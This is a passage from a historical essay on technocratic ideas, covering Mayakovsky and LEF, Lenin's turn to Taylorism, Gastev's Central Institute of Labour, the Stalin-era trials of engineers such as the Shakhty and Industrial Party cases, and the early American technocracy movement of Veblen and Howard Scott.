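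The state publishing house, Gosizdat, distributed *LEF*, and in 1924 it censored the journal. After Lenin died that January, Gosizdat began advertising busts of him in plaster, bronze, granite and marble. *LEF*'s editors wrote a leading article, "Don't Trade in Lenin!", asking the authorities not to print his face on plates and cigarette boxes or build a cult around a man who had opposed cults. Jangfeldt recounts in *Mayakovsky* that Gosizdat removed the page. The issue's contents list still gave the article as starting on page 3, but the copies on sale began at page 5. Mayakovsky never joined the Communist Party, but he was then writing a three-thousand-line poem about Lenin, which he dedicated to the party.

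The party did not yet insist on a single style. In its *Party Policy on Literature* (1925), the Central Committee denied that any art could be neutral in a class society, but it allowed rival literary currents. Within these limits Mayakovsky did well. He travelled to Paris, Berlin, Mexico and the United States when few Soviet citizens could leave, and brought home a Renault for Lili Brik, Osip's wife and, for many years, Mayakovsky's lover.

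This depended partly on Mayakovsky keeping quiet about state repression and later taking part in it. When the government deported a large group of intellectuals to Germany in 1922, he was in Berlin and did not protest. In 1928 he wrote a poem against mining engineers on trial for sabotage. The next year he signed a manifesto supporting the official campaign against Boris Pilnyak and Yevgeny Zamyatin, two novelists whose books had come out abroad. Salmon describes a series of small accommodations through which Mayakovsky, who had once defended writers against the state, came to defend the state against them.

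It did not protect Mayakovsky. Critics panned his play *The Bathhouse* in early 1930, and the dignitaries he had invited to an exhibition of twenty years of his work stayed away. In February he gave up his own group and joined RAPP, the Russian Association of Proletarian Writers, whose members had attacked him for years. A Soviet encyclopaedia that year called his rebelliousness petit bourgeois. He shot himself on 14 April 1930. Jangfeldt's account of his last days gives as much weight to sleeplessness, drink and a married actress's refusal to leave her husband as it does to the regime.

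Two years later the party abolished RAPP as well. *Reconstruction of Literary and Artistic Organizations* (1932), a decree of the Central Committee of the All-Union Communist Party, put all writers who supported the government into one union with a Communist faction and ordered similar changes in the other arts. The official reason was that the existing groups had become too narrow and might drift into "elitist withdrawal". The groups named in the decree were the proletarian ones, which had been the Futurists' most aggressive enemies. Mayakovsky's circle had already broken up, so there was no Futurist organisation left to dissolve.

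By 1935 Mayakovsky's books were barely in print. Lili Brik complained to Stalin in a letter that November, and Stalin wrote on it that Mayakovsky was the best and most gifted poet of the Soviet epoch and that indifference to his work was a crime. *Pravda* printed the verdict, Moscow named a square after him, and schoolchildren had to learn his poems. Boris Pasternak compared this to the forced planting of potatoes under Catherine the Great and called it Mayakovsky's second death, for which he bore no blame. The Italian regime had paid Marinetti as an academician while he was alive, but Mayakovsky was much more convenient to honour because he was dead and could not write another leading article.

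### Lenin's change of mind about Taylor

Lenin found labour science more useful than Futurist poetry, though he attacked labour science at first. *The Taylor System*, which he published in March 1914 and subtitled "Man's Enslavement by the Machine", describes how American experts attached a lamp to a worker's arm, photographed its path and cut out the movements they considered unnecessary. They also filmed a mechanic for a whole day, then gave him a higher bench so he didn't have to bend, and a boy to hand him the parts in a fixed order. Within days he was assembling the machine in a quarter of the time. Lenin expected the man's pay to rise by half at most, and to fall again once everybody had got used to the pace.

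At the end of the article, Lenin also complains that capitalists organised labour inside each factory but left chaos outside it, where goods passed through hundreds of middlemen who did not know what customers wanted. He concludes that Taylor's followers were unknowingly preparing for a time when workers' committees would apply the same principles to the whole of society and cut working hours by three-quarters.

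During the war Lenin studied Taylor's method more closely. In *Notebook "β" ("Beta")*, he copied figures from a German edition of Taylor's *Shop Management*, including an increase at Bethlehem from 16 to 57 tons moved per worker, and put three exclamation marks after the numbers.

By the time Lenin called for Russia to adopt the Taylor system in April 1918, the country's industry had collapsed. Workers were leaving for the villages to find food, and those who stayed bartered spare parts on the black market. Lenin told them that the Russian was a bad worker compared with people in advanced countries and that the government's task was to make the people learn to work. He wanted piece rates, and he said openly that the transition to socialism would require compulsion.

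Scholars disagree about how much Lenin's position on Taylorism had changed. The economist James Scoville thought the change dramatic. Devinatz (2003), in *Lenin as Scientific Manager Under Monopoly Capitalism, State Capitalism, and Socialism*, replies that the 1918 position was already present in the 1914 article, and that Lenin regarded Taylorism as a temporary measure for the transition, even calling the new labour discipline a "step back". The texts support Devinatz on the continuity, but Lenin's view of who should run the system did change a great deal. He gave that role to the workers' own committees in 1914 and to managers watched by commissars in 1918, and nobody set a date for the temporary measure to end.

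Lenin's opponents objected at once. The trade-union leader David Riazanov begged the Bolsheviks not to introduce piecework, which workers in western Europe had fought against for years, and proposed that each union take collective responsibility for a minimum output. The Left Communists, a faction inside Lenin's party, predicted that discipline from above would barely raise productivity and would destroy workers' initiative. Lenin dismissed their position as childish.

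In 1920 Trotsky went further and proposed conscripting labour as he had conscripted the army. Merkle, in *Management and Ideology*, quotes his argument that militarism, properly understood, was close to Taylorism because both used human strength wisely. Trotsky relied on an American engineer's report that Russian workers loafed for about half of all productive time, though he admitted that he had not checked the figure. He later suspected that some engineers had made the condition of the railways fit their alarming diagrams. Few Bolshevik leaders had ever worked in industry, so the specialists who supplied the numbers could influence policy without holding any office.

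### The electrification plan

The specialists' greatest public success came on 22 December 1920, when Lenin presented a plan for electrification to a congress of soviets in Moscow. A commission under Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, an engineer and an old Bolshevik, had worked on it since February with about two hundred scientists and technicians. In his speech, published as *Communism is Soviet Power + Electrification of the Whole Country* (1920), Lenin called the plan the party's second programme. It covered at least ten years and included estimates of the barrels of cement and millions of bricks needed. It would cost between 1,000 and 1,200 million gold roubles, more gold than the state had, so Lenin proposed to pay for it by granting concessions.

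The slogan in the title summarised an economic argument. Lenin thought that every small farmer who traded on his own account kept capitalism alive. He believed that only large-scale production in both agriculture and industry would change this, not closing the markets, and that such production required electric power.

The speech also contains some of Lenin's most technocratic sentences. He looked forward to a "very happy time" when politics would recede and engineers and agronomists would do most of the talking at congresses. He advised the delegates to learn from these experts but also to "keep an eye on their work", so the party would still set the agenda. The electrification plan succeeded in engineering terms, and the country passed its target for generating capacity in about 1931. Mayakovsky put electrification into his play *Mystery-Bouffe*, in a line about snatching God's thunderbolts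 quoted in *Electrification of the Countryside* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History).

### Gastev and the hammer blow

Gastev had worked in factories in Russia and France and had driven a tram. He knew Lenin from the revolution of 1905, but left the party in 1907 and became a syndicalist. His collection *Poetry of the Worker's Blow* (1918) made him famous. His next and last book of verse, *A Packet of Orders* (1921), consists largely of commands, including one to "engineer the everymen". He then gave up poetry for the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow, which he called his major work of art.

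Gastev's Central Institute of Labour had grown out of a smaller body that he set up in 1920, and it had Lenin's personal backing. In June 1921, as the country was entering a famine, Gastev wanted about half a million gold roubles for equipment. *The Social Research on Operation at the Central Institute of Labor* (Gastev, Petrov and Selivanova, 2026) records that Lenin told the finance commissariat this was impossible and asked whether Gastev could at least buy something in Germany with "the Romanov money".

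The institute's researchers began with one of the simplest jobs in a metal workshop, cutting metal with a hammer and chisel. They believed that most manual work combined two basic actions, striking and pressing. They considered chiselling the purest example of striking and filing the purest example of pressing, and thought a worker who had mastered both could learn other trades quickly.

To study a blow, the researchers attached small electric bulbs to the worker's moving arm and left a camera's shutter open during the swing. Each bulb drew a white line on the plate. A disk with openings spun rapidly in front of the lens, breaking the line into dashes. The openings passed at regular intervals, so longer dashes meant faster movement. The researchers measured the dashes and gaps to calculate speed, acceleration and force at each point in the swing, and used these to work out the most economical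 path. They turned the results into pictures and models of correct technique.

Trainees learned the hammer stroke standing in rows at identical benches. They first gripped a hammer that a machine moved for them, until they had learned the rhythm. Then they practised the stroke themselves, and went on to filing and other operations. They also used instruction cards, which Gastev had adapted from Taylor's. Each of Taylor's cards covered one particular task, but Gastev wrote general ones that applied to any operation.

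Gastev described the worker he wanted to create in two different ways. In a 1919 manifesto, he predicted that industry would mechanise everyday thinking as well as gestures. He wrote that one could then label individual proletarians A, B, C or 325,075, and that individual thinking would gradually become impossible. Zamyatin parodied such ideas in his novel *We*, whose characters have numbers for names. Gastev's advice a few years later was milder. He told workers to think a job through before starting, work steadily, rest before exhaustion, and step back calmly after a failure, according to IQ.HSE's *Everything According to Plan*. He distinguished his method from drill because he wanted it to develop the worker's ability to combine movements in new ways. He also opposed fixing industrial norms too rigidly because that would freeze methods at their current level, as Fore (2026) notes in *A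 Stack of Orders*.

The later writings are better evidence of what he wanted from actual trainees, though trainees whose arms were moved by a machine may have noticed little difference. The institute's own research was also evidence against the 1919 vision of the worker as an automaton. Nikolai Bernstein, a physiologist who worked there from 1922 to 1925, found that experienced workers never repeated a hammer blow exactly. The hammer's path varied less than the movements of the separate joints, because the shoulder, elbow and wrist constantly made small corrections to compensate for one another.

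### Bogdanov's objection

Alexander Bogdanov, a physician, philosopher and science fiction writer, was the most serious critic of all this. He had led the Bolsheviks with Lenin until the two quarrelled in 1909. In 1917 he helped found Proletkult, a network of workers' clubs and studios that aimed to create a proletarian culture independently of the party.

Bogdanov admired machine production and saw value in Taylor's studies. But as Rabinovich (2018) explains in *Red Golem*, he objected that Taylorism dulled workers by fixing their every movement and turned them into living machines, when modern machinery needed an alert human being to control it. If he was right, Taylorism would fail to make work more efficient as industry advanced.

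Bogdanov answered Gastev's manifesto the year it appeared. According to Coenen and Kazakova, he accused Gastev of confusing the regimented factories of the war with progress, and of a thirst for authority. He argued that a machine can enforce norms for work, but organising work takes individual skill and inherited experience, so workers who had only ever followed norms could not run an economy. Gastev had already dismissed Bogdanov's concern for continuity as "Eastern conservatism".

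Bogdanov lost the political argument mainly because Lenin would not tolerate a mass organisation outside party control, least of all one associated with an old rival. Proletkult had hundreds of thousands of members in 1920, and that autumn Lenin had it placed under Lunacharsky's commissariat. In December the Central Committee published a letter accusing its leaders of feeding workers bourgeois philosophy and Futurist art, although Bogdanov himself was no Futurist. He soon left the leadership. In 1923 the secret police held him for five weeks on suspicion of inspiring an opposition group. The government later gave him an institute for blood transfusion, so he too accepted state patronage, in a field where he could offer no competing idea of socialism. He died there in 1928 after exchanging blood with a student.

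### The Time League

Platon Kerzhentsev, a diplomat, journalist and theatre theorist, attacked Gastev's work as too narrow. He argued that an institute that perfected chisel strokes could do nothing about late trains or offices where nobody answered letters, and that it treated workers as objects of research. In 1923 Kerzhentsev founded the Time League as a mass movement. According to IQ.HSE, members had to record how they spent their own time, watch how their colleagues spent theirs, and report any waste. The army adopted some of the League's principles. Its members included Mayakovsky and Gastev himself.

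Gastev's supporters regarded the League's members as amateurs with notebooks. They argued that a country short of skilled labour should start with exact knowledge of simple operations and build on it. A conference in March 1924 adopted parts of both positions but largely endorsed the institute. The League had closed by 1926.

Kerzhentsev's movement was more democratic, since anybody could join, but also more intrusive. It asked members to inform on one another for idleness and to report their own idleness at home as well as at work. Kerzhentsev agreed with Gastev on the question that worried Bogdanov. When critics complained that planning each minute would turn people into automata, he replied that automatic movement was an advantage because it spared the higher nerve centres.

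### In the factories

Despite the conferences, few factories introduced scientific management properly. Managers generally pressed workers to produce more without making the improvements to methods and tools that Taylor had considered essential. Piece rates spread everywhere, and Merkle describes plants in the early 1930s where even machine repair was paid by the piece. A rate-setter estimated the time for mending each part, usually without understanding the job, and earned a bonus for cutting that time. Workers who could not otherwise make a living wage ran machines without stopping to oil them. At the new Ford-designed plant in Gorky, the assembly line carried a mixture of trucks, buses and cars, with no two vehicles alike.

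The gap widened after 1935, when the coal miner Aleksei Stakhanov mined fourteen times his quota in one shift and the party demanded imitators everywhere. An engineer at a steel plant in Nikopol put his best workers, tools and materials into a single shift while reporters watched. That shift beat its quota by 8 per cent, but the other two shifts lost more output than it had gained.

Much of this testimony comes from disappointed foreigners and from the Nikopol engineer, Victor Kravchenko, who later defected, and all of them had reasons to remember the worst. Merkle nevertheless uses it to argue that Taylorism, in a distorted form, mattered a great deal in the Soviet Union. She points out that Walter Polakov, a former member of Gantt's New Machine, had the whole first Five-Year Plan drawn up on Gantt's charts. Her evidence that Taylorism influenced planners is strong, but it does not show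 that anyone on the factory floor worked more scientifically, and on that point the sceptics have the better case.

Gastev's institute was a partial exception. It is usually credited with training half a million workers and some 20,000 instructors by 1938, which would make it a large technical school. Former peasants could learn a trade there in a few months, which was useful to them whatever the merits of Gastev's theory.

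### Purges and survivors

In the second half of the 1930s officials began to call applied labour research "bourgeois". The police arrested Gastev in September 1938. A military court sentenced him to death on fabricated charges on 14 April 1939, and a firing squad shot him the next day. Older reference works give 1941 as the year of his death, a date that circulated while the record of the sentence was secret. The police had shot Tretyakov in 1937. Punin died in a labour camp in 1953.

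Loyalty does not explain who survived, since Gastev and Tretyakov were both loyal. Osip Brik, who had worked for the secret police in the early 1920s, died of a heart attack in 1945. The economist Stanislav Strumilin, another member of the Time League, favoured cautious growth targets in the 1920s, changed his mind when caution became dangerous, and lived until 1974. Kerzhentsev adapted best. From 1936 he ran the state committee that controlled the arts, and in that post attacked the experimental theatre of Vsevolod Meyerhold, who had staged Mayakovsky's plays.

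The state had given the Futurists and labour scientists museums to fill, paper for thousands of copies, foreign machines in a year of famine, and half a million pupils, which no other patron in Russia could supply. But by 1930 a Soviet poet could hardly publish except through the state, and a labour scientist had no other employer. Marinetti, by contrast, was rich enough to print his own manifestos, and Taylor went on advising other firms after Bethlehem Steel dismissed him in 1901. Soviet writers' last alternative had been to publish abroad, and Mayakovsky helped to end that when he joined the campaign against Pilnyak and Zamyatin.

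Gastev's institute outlived him. The aviation industry took it over and eventually made it into a research institute for aircraft production.

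## Soviet engineers accused of plotting to rule, 1928–1931

Stalin's government could shoot Gastev and keep his institute running, but engineers were much harder to replace. At the time of the revolution, Russia had only about 15,000 of them, compared with about 40,000 in Britain. Few were Bolsheviks, and many had supported the liberal Constitutional Democrats. Lenin still paid them high salaries and intervened to save some whom the secret police had arrested. *From Inzhener to ITR* (Vidumsky, 2011) quotes Lenin's view that one must spare a good specialist "even if he is reactionary to the n-th degree".

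Until 1928 these "bourgeois specialists", as the party called people who had begun their careers before the revolution, had more political influence than they ever had under the tsar. They held senior posts in the ministries and worked on everything from the metric system to industrial planning. Except for Krzhizhanovsky, every member of the commission that drew up the electrification plan was a bourgeois specialist. The commission then became Gosplan, the State Planning Committee. According to Kojevnikov's *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity*, many Bolsheviks thought the specialists had talked the party into a risky venture when the existing infrastructure badly needed repair. Lenin sided with the specialists. He and his colleagues had an almost religious faith in science, but they also regarded Marxism as a science, so they never thought that engineers had the final say.

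In the factories, a communist "red director" looked after staff and politics while an old specialist made the technical decisions. Engineers also had a professional association that the party did not control. In 1922 it described the engineer as "a citizen of the highest qualifications" who would develop Russia's industry whatever the political situation.

### Palchinsky and the Dnieper dam

Peter Palchinsky, a mining engineer, was one of the association's founders. In 1901 the tsarist government sent him to Ukraine to find out why coal production was falling, and he produced tables and drawings showing that miners lived four families to a house, with earthen floors. According to *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*, a Christian Science Monitor review of Loren Graham's book about him, he was sent into exile in Siberia after he tried to publish them. The Bolsheviks jailed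 him in 1917 because he had joined the Provisional Government, but a friend persuaded Lenin that he could be useful.

Palchinsky believed that workers' training, health, housing and family life affected output as much as machinery did, so an engineer who ignored them would also get the technical answer wrong. He therefore wanted to change the role of engineers. Governments had always chosen a project and then asked engineers how to build it. Palchinsky wanted engineers to become active planners who would suggest where development should happen and what form it should take, as Graham explains in a passage quoted in Saint-Andre's *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III*.

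The hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper, the largest in the world, was a good test of this approach. The site lay in a thinly populated region rich in coal. Much of the electricity would have to travel far to reach its users, and coal-fired stations were an obvious alternative. Palchinsky warned the government not to build giant dams until somebody had worked out the cost of transmission and surveyed the river in detail. Leonid Ramzin, a specialist in heat engineering, thought a series of small coal-burning stations would be cheaper. Palchinsky also took into account the accidents and bad housing that came with rushed construction. Relocated workers on the great Soviet projects often lacked adequate winter shelter, and many died of exposure and disease. Palchinsky considered such deaths inefficient as well as unjust.

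He may have been wrong about the Dnieper, since a dam burns no fuel and can run for decades. But his main demand was that someone compare the alternatives before construction started, and Stalin's government went ahead without a proper comparison. The *Monitor*'s reviewer treats the Chernobyl accident of 1986 as an inevitable result of the same habits, but the history of a few projects isn't enough to prove that.

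### The Shakhty trial

Early in 1928 the state prosecutor announced that the secret police, the OGPU, had discovered sabotage in the Donbass coal industry. Fitzpatrick (1983), in *Politics of Soviet Industrialization*, thinks the local police began the case and Stalin then took it up. Fifty-three engineers and managers from around the mining town of Shakhty went on trial in Moscow on 18 May, in a former noblemen's club packed with spectators and film cameras. The prosecutor, Nikolai Krylenko, accused them of raising costs, disorganising the mines and misusing imported equipment to prepare for a foreign invasion. The crime was called "wrecking", and villagers also used the Russian word for wreckers, *vrediteli*, for the vermin that spoiled their grain.

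The case rested on confessions. The American reporter Eugene Lyons counted ten defendants who had confessed and denounced others before the trial, and six who had admitted only their own guilt. One man tried to retract his confession, saying he had signed it because of threats. Another missed a day in court because, his lawyers said, he was hallucinating rifles pointed at his heart.

The court acquitted four of the fifty-three, sentenced thirty-eight to prison and condemned eleven to death. The authorities commuted six of the death sentences and shot the other five men. Accounts that give six executions have probably swapped the numbers of commutations and executions. Some also give thirty-four prison terms, apparently because they count four suspended sentences separately.

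In April, before the verdict, Stalin told the Central Committee that the affair proved the country had internal as well as external enemies. He proposed giving the red directors full authority over their factories and training new engineers from the working class. Fitzpatrick calls the campaign against experts one of his first truly dictatorial acts. He seems to have consulted hardly anyone, and the campaign dismayed the communists who ran government departments, because they relied on the experts they employed.

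### How caution became a crime

Behind the stories of spies and saboteurs, Fitzpatrick finds a simpler complaint that the experts did not believe industry could meet the highest targets of the first Five-Year Plan. She thinks this accusation was probably true. Stalin had staked his authority on those targets, so an engineer who said that a steelworks could not reach its quota was contradicting the leadership, even if he was only making a technical calculation.

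Local officials had their own reasons to welcome the arrests. Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, started building a huge machinery plant, Uralmash, before Moscow had agreed to pay for it. The national metals administration ordered a halt more than once because money was short and the project looked technically doubtful. When the police arrested S. A. Khrennikov, the dominant figure in that administration, the plant's supporters were jubilant and readily believed he was a wrecker.

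Khrennikov had obstructed new investment, whereas Adam Svitsyn, the technical director of a Ukrainian steel trust, wanted more of it. The police accused Svitsyn of serving the former owners of the steelworks at Stalino (now Donetsk) by pressing to repair and replace its worn-out equipment. In 1930 the equipment at the Ukrainian plants was deteriorating alarmingly fast.

By then communist writers had a theory that covered both men. The British communist R. Page Arnot wrote in International Press Correspondence (1930), a bulletin of the international communist movement, that the conspirators had first tried to hold industry back with minimum plans. When the party demanded rapid growth, they had switched to "super-maximum plans", so large that they would tie up the country's capital for years. Under this theory, an engineer could be accused of wrecking whether his estimates were too low or too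 high.

### Palchinsky's death and the Industrial Party

The police arrested Palchinsky in April 1928 but did not put him on trial with the Shakhty engineers. Vidumsky suggests that he may have refused to cooperate, which would have made him useless in a trial that relied on confessions. The police shot him in secret in May 1929, and his wife Nina learned of his death from the newspapers. The following year the prosecution named him as an early leader of a conspiracy called the Industrial Party.

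Eight engineers and professors, with Ramzin as the chief defendant, stood trial between 25 November and 7 December 1930 for belonging to the Industrial Party. The prosecution claimed that the party had about 2,000 members, whom it did not name, and was working with Russian émigré businessmen and the French general staff. According to the prosecution, the members planned to sabotage the economy, after which foreign armies would invade. The alleged plot also included T. E. Lawrence (Lawrence of Arabia).

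As the trial opened, columns of factory workers marched past the building, chanting for death. The American communist newspaper Daily Worker (1930) called the demonstration an answer to foreign papers that thought the indictment a fabrication. Inside, the atmosphere was more relaxed. *Rivalling Hollywood*, a report cabled by the United Press Association, describes film cameras clacking while judges and prisoners smoked, and Ramzin taking copious notes with an ear trumpet at hand. *Wreckers on Trial*, the English record of the trial edited by Rothstein (1931), gives the defendants' statements one after another, and all eight had spoken by the third day.

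The foreign papers were right, as the prosecution had no evidence except these confessions and the testimony of other imprisoned engineers. Stalin's letters, which historians could read only decades later, show that he ordered Ramzin's arrest in late August 1930 and was already deciding what message the published testimony should carry. In October, after reading Ramzin's statement, he told the head of the OGPU whom to charge next and asked for more detail about the date of the alleged invasion.

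The Hungarian communist Béla Kun, writing in the same issue of International Press Correspondence as Arnot, claimed that the defendants had disguised their plot with the ideology of the "rule of the engineers". He wrote that French generals, not the engineers, would have held power and that capitalism would have returned. Krylenko made the same argument in court. According to Press Association's *Dramatic Russian Trial*, he ridiculed Ramzin as a dupe of monarchists and capitalists and called him a serf.

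This contempt had a basis in Marxist theory. Stalin told the novelist H. G. Wells in 1934 that technical experts could play no independent part in history because they were not a class. An engineer, he said, worked "as he is ordered", in the interests of his employers. By that reasoning, engineers who disagreed with the party had to be acting for someone else, most obviously the old owners or foreign governments, so a dispute about the cost of a dam could become evidence of treason.

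The court convicted all eight men, but the state executed none of them. Ramzin, who had confessed for three hours on the first day, continued his research in prison, received a Stalin Prize in 1943 and died in 1948.

### How much technocratic thinking there was

The conspiracy was invented, but some of the ideas attributed to the engineers were real. Kendall Bailes, the historian who has studied this question most closely, argued in a 1974 article that many Soviet engineers did hold technocratic views and that one purpose of the terror was to frighten them out of those views. He used "technocratic" broadly, to describe the belief that technical people should have wider social responsibilities, especially in making government policy. Palchinsky and his association clearly believed this, and the specialists at Gosplan were already putting it into practice.

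Palchinsky wanted a say in where to build and complained that the government did not listen. That falls well short of technocracy in the strict sense. Vidumsky accepts much of Bailes's account but thinks Bailes failed to show that Stalin saw technocracy as a serious threat, and Vidumsky is probably right. Russia had about 18,000 engineers in 1928. They had no armed men or popular following, and ordinary workers resented their salaries.

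Bailes himself put more weight on the struggle inside the party. Stalin's main rivals, Nikolai Bukharin and the head of government, Aleksei Rykov, opposed the pace of his economic programme, and Rykov had protected the specialists. Calling the experts wreckers made politicians who shared their caution look like accomplices. Other historians stress Stalin's wish to win over workers by presenting industrialisation as a class war. Stalin could easily have had both aims, but the timing supports Bailes's emphasis. In December 1930, the month of the verdict, speakers at the Central Committee accused the remaining moderates of giving the wreckers hope, and the committee removed Rykov.

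Nobody knows how many engineers the police arrested between 1928 and 1932. The usual estimates, which Vidumsky takes from Bailes, run from 2,000 to 7,000. The lower figure is the official Soviet one, and the higher comes from a newspaper of the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' socialist rivals, which had informants inside the country. According to both sources, most of those arrested were university-trained engineers in heavy industry. There were only a little over 10,000 of these, so the Menshevik figure would mean that the police arrested up to 70 per cent of them. The official figure looks too low, because it is suspiciously close to the supposed membership of the Industrial Party and because the authorities charged 2,520 specialists in the Moscow region in 1931 alone, although some of those may have been technicians.

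### The party's own engineers

By 1931 the economy was in such disorder that Stalin needed the surviving engineers. In June he announced that part of the old technical intelligentsia had come over to the Soviet side. The Moscow region had 1,620 wrecking cases in the first nine months of the year and 56 in the last three. Some convicted engineers had never stopped working. N. I. Khrustalev was a prisoner when he served as chief engineer of the White Sea Canal, which other prisoners dug.

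Engineers who were still free received higher pay, better housing and access to special food shops. They could also join VARNITSO, an association under party discipline, which according to Vidumsky promised its members immunity from the secret police. It grew from 1,000 members in 1929 to 11,000 in 1932. In return, the engineers supported the regime in public, but they had little chance to bargain over the terms of this alliance. Old specialists had often criticised the plan openly before the trials, but they largely stopped afterwards.

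Meanwhile the party was training their replacements. The number of engineers in industry rose from 18,000 to 74,000 during the first Five-Year Plan, and most of the new students were workers or workers' children. Their training was extremely narrow. By 1936 Soviet colleges taught about 900 engineering specialities, with separate degrees for designing locomotives and railway cars. Graham later met a woman whose degree was in ball bearings for paper mills.

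The new courses left out business economics and the comparison of alternative solutions, the two skills that Palchinsky's approach most required. Zara Witkin, an American construction engineer, wrote that none of the engineers at a technical council he attended in 1932 could do a cost analysis. He also spent three days going from office to office looking for someone willing to approve his design for a timber depot. People had good reason to avoid signing things when any failure might count as wrecking. But the country needed thousands of engineers at once, and a narrow course was quicker to teach. Many graduates eventually learned their jobs well, and the courses were a real opportunity for people who had expected to remain labourers all their lives.

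Some of these graduates eventually ran the country. In *Technology and Society under Lenin and Stalin*, Bailes (1978) traces more than three quarters of the Politburo's then-recent members, including Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, to the technical intelligentsia. Judged by diplomas alone, the Politburo came closer than any Italian institution to the government of technicians that Marinetti had proposed in 1918, but these men had risen through the party, and many had hardly worked as engineers. Kojevnikov sees the influence of their education mainly in a lasting fondness for large dams, canals and railways.

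Technical judgement could still change policy when it came from a trusted insider. Viacheslav Malyshev, a railway worker whom the party sent to engineering college at 27, became a minister at 37 and later oversaw nuclear weapons. In 1954 he headed a commission of atomic experts which concluded that there was no practical defence against hydrogen bombs and that about a hundred large ones could end human life. Kojevnikov credits the commission's arguments with helping to persuade Nikita Khrushchev to declare in 1956 that major wars were avoidable. Malyshev's senior position in the party gave him access that Palchinsky never had.

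After destroying engineers' ability to disagree in public, the party gave people with technical training more power than they had in almost any other country. Engineers regained that ability slowly and at great personal risk. The technical intelligentsia produced the largest group of later Soviet dissenters, including Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb.

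## The American technocracy movement

Stalin's prosecutors invented a party of engineers who wanted to rule, but the United States had a real movement with that ambition. It had an office, distributed pamphlets and reached a national radio audience one evening in January 1933. Its leader, Howard Scott, wanted to abolish money and elections and let engineers run North America. American newspapers covered the idea heavily for a few months. Scott then led a smaller and much stricter organisation until his death in 1970. He never governed or worked for anyone who did, but his followers adopted uniforms, salutes and a rule of obedience even though no dictator had asked them to.

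### Veblen's soviet of technicians

The movement's theory came largely from Thorstein Veblen. In essays published in 1919 and collected in 1921 as *The Engineers and the Price System*, he argued that American industry had become a single interlocking system that only engineers understood. Its owners, he wrote, had turned into financiers who knew little about production and made money by restricting output to keep prices up, which he called sabotage. He thought engineers could stop it, because industry could not run for long without them, and he sketched a "soviet of technicians" to replace the owners. Engineers would fill its central directorate, economists would advise them, and nobody with business training could hold a responsible post.

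Veblen did not expect technicians to take over industry soon. According to *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970), he set two conditions for any attempt. The technicians would first have to explain the industrial system to the public through a long campaign of inquiry and publicity. They would also need a common understanding with the workers in transport and the main industries. He ended by assuring the owners they had nothing to worry about "just yet".

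William Smyth, a Californian engineer, coined the word "technocracy" in the same year. He used it for a system in which experts would coordinate industry "to effect the will of the people", a more democratic meaning than Scott's followers later gave it.

Veblen was then joining the newly founded New School in New York, where a few engineers and economists gathered around him. One was Scott, who presented himself as an engineer and at various times worked on construction sites and sold floor polish. Guido Marx, a lecturer Veblen had invited from California, could not believe that Scott was a trained technician. Scott's main idea was to survey American industry, which Marx thought would require the staff of a census bureau.

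In 1920 Scott became chief engineer of a new group, the Technical Alliance. Its prospectus listed Veblen, the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz and the physicist Richard Tolman among its organisers, but nobody had consulted most of the people on the list, and Veblen complained about the use of his name. The Alliance produced studies of industrial waste, coal and milk distribution, as well as a study of the lumber industry for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. It broke up in the spring of 1921, when Scott refused a committee's request for the accounts.

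### The craze of 1932–33

Scott regained public attention in the depths of the Depression. Walter Rautenstrauch, head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, had given him space for an "Energy Survey", and an architects' relief committee supplied twenty or thirty unemployed draughtsmen to chart a century of American production, employment and energy use. By August 1932 they had finished about 150 of a planned 3,000 charts.

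Scott used the charts to argue that machines were making more goods with less human labour every year. Since most people could buy goods only with wages, he reasoned, each improvement in machinery left more goods to sell and fewer people able to pay for them. He concluded that no reform could save what he called, after Veblen, the price system, and that unemployment would rise until it collapsed. In 1932, three years after the 1929 crash, he also said that the charts up to 1920 had pointed to a crash in 1930.

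With more than eleven million Americans out of work, many people found the argument convincing. In Los Angeles, one press sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet on technocracy in two days and another 40,000 in two weeks. The journalist Bruce Bliven reported that books about it were appearing at a rate of one a day, and that Scott repudiated nearly all of them.

Scott's examples were unreliable. He described a machine that could lay eight miles of road a day with only two workers. Temple (1944) pointed out in *Technocracy* that the machine also needed about thirty-five trucks to supply it and a large gang of labourers to build feeder lanes by hand. Paul Temple was a pen name of Hal Draper, an American Marxist and a hostile critic, though he had read the pamphlets closely. Scott was right that machines could destroy jobs faster than an economy in depression created them, a problem economists had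 discussed since the eighteenth century. But he wrote in *Harper's Magazine* that technology "has swept away the human worker", when millions of Americans still worked on assembly lines.

On 13 January 1933 Scott addressed a banquet of bankers, industrialists, economists and artists at the Hotel Pierre in New York, and radio stations across the country carried the speech. By all accounts it was a disaster. He groped for words, sneered, and left sentences unfinished. On how engineers would come to power, he said that "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power" and wished everybody a happy landing. He later said that he had left his sickbed to speak, and later still that someone had drugged him.

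Columbia's president disowned the project five days later, and by 24 January Rautenstrauch and three other leading members had resigned.

### Two organisations

The remaining supporters disagreed about who should run the movement. According to Charles Bonner, somebody at a meeting of the factions asked Scott whether the movement would be democratic. Scott said nothing, but Eleanor Steele, whom he later married, answered that of course it would, "but Howard should always have the power of veto". Bonner said that her answer settled the matter for his side. They built up a rival body, the Continental Committee on Technocracy, which the writer Harold Loeb came to direct. Scott's group became Technocracy Inc.

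Both groups attended a convention in Chicago that June. *Time* magazine quoted Scott as saying that "Bayonets will line up those who wilfully refuse to join the movement". Scott denied ever advocating force. Loeb thought the convention divided the members, with those who wanted picked men in key positions to seize power after a collapse going to Scott, and utopians, anarchists and left-wing liberals joining the Committee.

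Loeb wanted a government department, under elected politicians, to organise production. In 1934 his group obtained federal money for a survey of how much American industry could produce if nothing held it back. Scott published the group's salaries, the highest of which was Loeb's $45 a week, and said he was surprised that Roosevelt's political machine paid his competitors so little.

Local branches of the Committee were free to form almost any alliance. In Washington State, most of its members merged with a reform group, which joined with others to take over the local Democratic Party. The Communists eventually captured the resulting federation. Branches elsewhere drifted into other causes, and by late 1936 the Committee had broken up. Democratic politics had absorbed its members about as thoroughly as Mussolini's party absorbed the Italian competence groups, but the Committee's members had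 joined voluntarily and could leave. Scott concluded that alliances were fatal and avoided them.

### The Technate

Scott's planned state, the Technate, would cover North America from Panama to the North Pole and, on some of his maps, part of South America. The geophysicist M. King Hubbert, who later became famous for predicting the peak of American oil production, helped him work out the details in the *Technocracy Study Course* of 1934.

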